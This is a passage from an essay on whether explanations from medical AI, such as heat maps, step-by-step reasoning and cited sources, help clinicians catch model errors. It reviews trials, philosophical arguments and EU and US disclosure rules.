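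For patients over 80, the heat map could reveal the bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues for replacing explanations with verification, partly by citing the 9.1-point drop in accuracy among clinicians who saw heat maps. The trial shows that clinicians could still follow the model with a usable clue in front of them, but not that the heat maps did harm, since accuracy fell further without them.

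The trial is limited because its participants were younger than clinicians in general and answered a web survey instead of treating patients. Clinicians who use one tool for months might learn where it fails. But they would also work under time pressure. In an editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expected that pressure to make such errors more likely. Real biases are also seldom as easy to spot as those in the trial.

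### Why the heat maps did not help

To catch the bias from a heat map, a clinician who saw highlighted bones had to realise that they were irrelevant to the diagnosis, guess that the model was using thin bones as a sign of old age, and conclude that it was giving most old people the same diagnosis. A trusting clinician could easily have taken the highlighting as a useful clue instead, because frail people often have thin bones and also catch pneumonia more easily.

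Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased for or against particular groups of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers thought that clinicians might need more training and experience with explanations, and that images might be a poor way to show what a model is doing.

Awareness has probably grown since then. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62 per cent were concerned that AI could replicate human biases. But being concerned about bias in general does not give a clinician the skill to find it in a particular model. *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* reports a survey of 19 clinicians, who rated explainability the most important factor in whether they could trust a model. About 80 per cent did not know how to analyse a model's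 errors.

Clinicians also have a strong tendency to agree with a machine, known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An explanation has to overcome this bias to help when the model is wrong.

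Heat maps also seem to add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5 per cent when they also saw heat maps, but the difference between the two was not significant.

### Explanations in sentences

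Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, so clinicians don't have to work out what a highlighted patch means. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with CT or MRI scans to 101 radiologists in the United States. Some worked without help. The rest saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

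Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses gave no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures give little support for that conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong answers 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw only a diagnosis and a brief text followed wrong answers 25.0 per cent of the time if the text was correct and 30.6 per cent if it was not. The reasoning therefore did not help radiologists reject wrong answers any more than a brief text did. It compared well only with the list of five, where radiologists followed wrong first choices in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

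The radiologists do not seem to have checked the steps closely either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they accepted the diagnosis 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent when the reasoning was sound. Some of the improvement also came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its steps (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75 per cent). When Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

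An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a similar result. Written explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants rejected 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

If those figures held in a hospital, the value of explanations would depend on how often the model was right. With a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases, explanations would lead people to accept about 4 more correct answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. For a group of patients in whom the same model is right in only 20 of 100 cases, people would accept about 1 more correct answer and 2 more wrong ones. Average accuracy could therefore improve even if explanations didn't help the patients for whom the model is often wrong.

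*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations from a language model made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

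### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A model can also cite its sources, which offers the kind of justification that Clancey found missing from MYCIN. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to what it finds. Forty-six physicians, most of them experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could revise their own answers.

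The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Checking whether a source supported CORA's answer was sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8 per cent of the others.

In 48 cases, the physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

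These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves whether a source gave support. Those already half persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the source more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much of the overall gain came from them. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who opens a source and finds something relevant may stop checking too soon, even though a passage can be accurate and on topic without answering the question about this patient.

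None of these trials gave clinicians a reconstruction. Each explanation covered one case, and the clinician had to infer any general fault. Jabbour's participants might have done better with a single sentence about the model as a whole, such as "This model tends to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80." Someone with more time and data than a ward doctor could establish this before a hospital starts using the model. People disagree about whether clinicians also need to follow the model's reasons.

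### Test the model as one tests a drug

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that explanations do not help clinicians catch a model's errors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. London thinks medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that it is most important to test carefully whether an intervention helps patients. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote his warning that if people value explanations above such testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

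The trials give London some support. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who were given its explanations. If a model is that accurate, a doctor who overrules it whenever its reasoning looks odd may do more harm than good.

Suppose, though, that a hospital buys a model for diagnosing respiratory failure that did well in tests on thousands of patients, all under 80. An 86-year-old woman arrives, and the model gives her a high probability of pneumonia. On London's view, the doctor has no evidence that the model works for patients her age. Doctors are used to this, because they often treat patients who would not have qualified for a drug's trial. The doctor can give the prediction little weight and rely on the examination.

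That works if the doctor can see how the patient differs from the people the model was tested on, as with age, which is on the chart. But a model can also fail because of the X-ray machine, or because a hospital orders its tests in a different sequence. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 per cent accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In clinics, where many photographs were blurred or badly lit, it often could not read them, and it became a burden to the nurses. The patients had the disease the system was built to detect, but their photographs differed from those used to test it.

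### Explanations that do not give the model's reasons

Boris Babic and colleagues share London's doubts about explanations, but for a different reason. They argue that an explanation produced after the fact gives people a false sense of understanding, because it comes from a second model and may not match the reasons for the first model's output. Theunissen and Browning make the related point that if both models are opaque, a clinician who relies on the explanation has to trust two systems instead of one.

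The explanation software will draw a heat map for the 86-year-old that is just as neat as the one it drew for a 50-year-old, and the map won't show that the model has never been tested on people her age. A doctor who took Babic's advice would ignore the heat map and go back to the model's test results, and so would treat her as London would.

Jabbour's trial supports only part of this argument. The heat maps showed which parts of the images the biased models relied on, but the clinicians struggled to draw the right conclusion from them. So an unfaithful explanation can mislead a doctor, and a doctor may still miss the model's error when the explanation is faithful.

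### Arguing with the model

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue that explanations are valuable to doctors, comparing a transparent model to a colleague who gives reasons. In their example, a doctor prefers treatment X, but the model recommends treatment Y. She finds that the recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the model had been opaque, she would have had to either follow her own judgement, which would lead to a worse decision on average, or act against it without knowing where it went wrong.

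They treat transparency as a benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy, rather than as a necessity. They count an explanation produced after the fact only if it closely matches how the model works, and they concede that such a close match may be impossible for the models most worth using.

If explanations help only when they give a doctor something to dispute, some of the negative evidence does not count against them. Heat maps that show only a location would give a doctor little to dispute, and Lim and colleagues read Jabbour's results as a reason to design better explanations and train clinicians to use them. That may be right, but this prediction needs a trial. The radiologists who accepted correct diagnoses with faulty reasoning had plain-language explanations they could have disputed, and these did not make them more critical.

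Lim and colleagues also warn against asking a language model for justifications unconnected to how a recommendation came about. They compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. A patient would be foolish to take comfort from the arguments, because the rhetorician could have defended the opposite decision as well.

Lim and colleagues are less cautious about odd reasons. In one of their examples, a model recommends palliative care to a patient called Hal partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton might stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use this to start a conversation with Hal about what he values. But the link could equally be a quirk of the training data, and someone who is good at finding sensible interpretations will also find one when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

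For the 86-year-old, their approach has an advantage over test results because it doesn't require anyone to have tested the model on people over 80. If the doctor can see that the model raised the probability because of the patient's age, she can ask whether age should count so heavily when this woman has no fever and has swollen ankles, which point to heart failure. To do this, she needs a faithful explanation, enough knowledge to judge it and time to do so. Lim and colleagues accept that emergencies may not allow the time, and respiratory failure is often an emergency.

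### Doctors who help to build the model

A doctor can also learn how a model works by taking part in its development. Peter Winter and Annamaria Carusi studied a project to build an AI tool for diagnosing pulmonary hypertension early. This rare disease raises the blood pressure in the lungs. In *(De)troubling Transparency*, they describe clinicians and developers working together to question the data, build the software and train the model. On their account, epistemic transparency grew out of this collaboration and could not simply be added to the finished tool.

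NEOMYCIN's builders had likewise needed help from the people who wrote MYCIN's rules. Clinicians who helped choose the training cases know things that no heat map can show, such as why the team left out certain patients. For the 86-year-old, such a clinician could say at once whether the team had considered people over 80. But Winter and Carusi studied a single project, and a doctor in another hospital who sees only the output will not necessarily know what the project's members learned.

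Theunissen and Browning propose passing on such knowledge through what they call an institutional explanation, an account of why clinicians should rely on a system in a particular setting. It covers who designed the system, who advised them, what they were trying to predict, how they tested it, which patients it is unsuitable for, and when someone will check it again. They compare it to people's reasons for trusting a surgeon, which have more to do with years of training and supervision than with the consent form.

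Theunissen and Browning's example is the asthma rule, which is safe to use only if the doctor knows that it assumes the usual prompt care. They add that a list of important inputs would not have helped, since it would only have named asthma. But they underrate how much the readable model helped. If the doctors had not seen a rule that looked wrong, there might have been nothing to put in the institutional explanation.

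Institutional explanations suit what many clinicians want. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared more about how to act on an output than about technical transparency, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians left most questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but said they had little support when a tool seemed uncertain or made an error.

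The approach depends on institutions being honest and thorough. Theunissen and Browning describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have more chemotherapy because a model predicted it would reduce her risk of recurrence. The doctors could not tell her how the model's developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when it had last been evaluated.

### What a clinician can check

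*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before they trust an AI tool, including whether the developers studied similar patients, how they defined what the model predicts, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable. Clinicians don't need to understand neural networks to ask these questions, and the cases in the following table show why the answers matter.

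| What to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training population | Researchers tested pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on white people. The devices often overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. |
| Definitions of inputs | In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero meant a normal or missing value. |
| Validation at other hospitals | Classifiers for COVID-19 that were almost perfect on images from familiar sources did much worse on images from elsewhere. |
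| Known failures | A model can have good average accuracy and still diagnose pneumonia in most people over 80. |
| Monitoring | A tool that predicted which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate could become unreliable as the virus, the patients and the treatments changed. |

A model's inputs deserve particular attention because a variable can depend on the habits of one hospital. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, with a visit from a priest as one of its strong predictors. A visit is a good sign that staff expect the patient to die, but the predictions could go wrong if the hospital began offering visits to everyone, or if a patient had no religion.

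Validation can also show how far ahead a model predicts well. *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* describes a tool that its developers designed with clinicians and tested on patients from a second hospital group. When they swapped the training and testing groups, one of their models predicted survival well for the first 12 months and less well after that. A doctor who knows this can rely on the model for one-year survival but not for five-year survival.

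Monitoring a model is the hospital's job, because no doctor sees enough patients to notice that its accuracy has dropped by a few points, or that the drop affects only one group. Early in the pandemic, hospitals that used a prediction tool from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, had little other guidance. Theunissen and Browning think that using it was defensible at first, but that after eight months, when doctors knew far more about the disease, it was no longer reasonable to keep using it without an independent test.

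These checks would help with the 86-year-old only if the maker had recorded its test patients' ages and the hospital had passed them on to the clinician. Clinicians therefore depend on what makers are required to disclose.

### What makers have to disclose

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to state its purpose, the patients it suits, its performance, and its known limitations and remaining risks. For most AI devices, an independent certifying organisation also examines a detailed technical file, which the public cannot see. Makers must publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so much diagnostic software is exempt.

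The EU's AI Act will also require the instructions for high-risk systems to cover foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm, the kind of input data the system needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

The US FDA requires a device's labelling to give its intended use, directions and warnings. It also publishes summaries of the evidence for the devices it clears, although these can contain little about the training data. Its non-binding guidance recommends that makers describe the model and its data more fully.

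A 2016 US law comes closer to requiring disclosure of a model's reasons. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law does not require this of all software, and software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption.

From January 2025, a more detailed federal rule required makers of certified electronic health records to give users 31 pieces of information about the predictive tools they supplied, including the data used in development, the inputs, the results of any external validation and the uses to avoid. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them.

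*Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and cancer care, cites a "reality-check" by Fehr and colleagues, who concluded that opaque medical AI will remain hard to trust or audit unless regulators enforce substantial public disclosure.

Even the fullest of these disclosures gives the origin of the data, the inputs and the error rates, but not the steps between input and output. It also does not require anyone to test an account of those steps by intervention, so it is not a reconstruction. It can still expose a serious fault. A table of errors by age group would have revealed the problem with the model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, although it would not have shown that the model detected their age from their bones.
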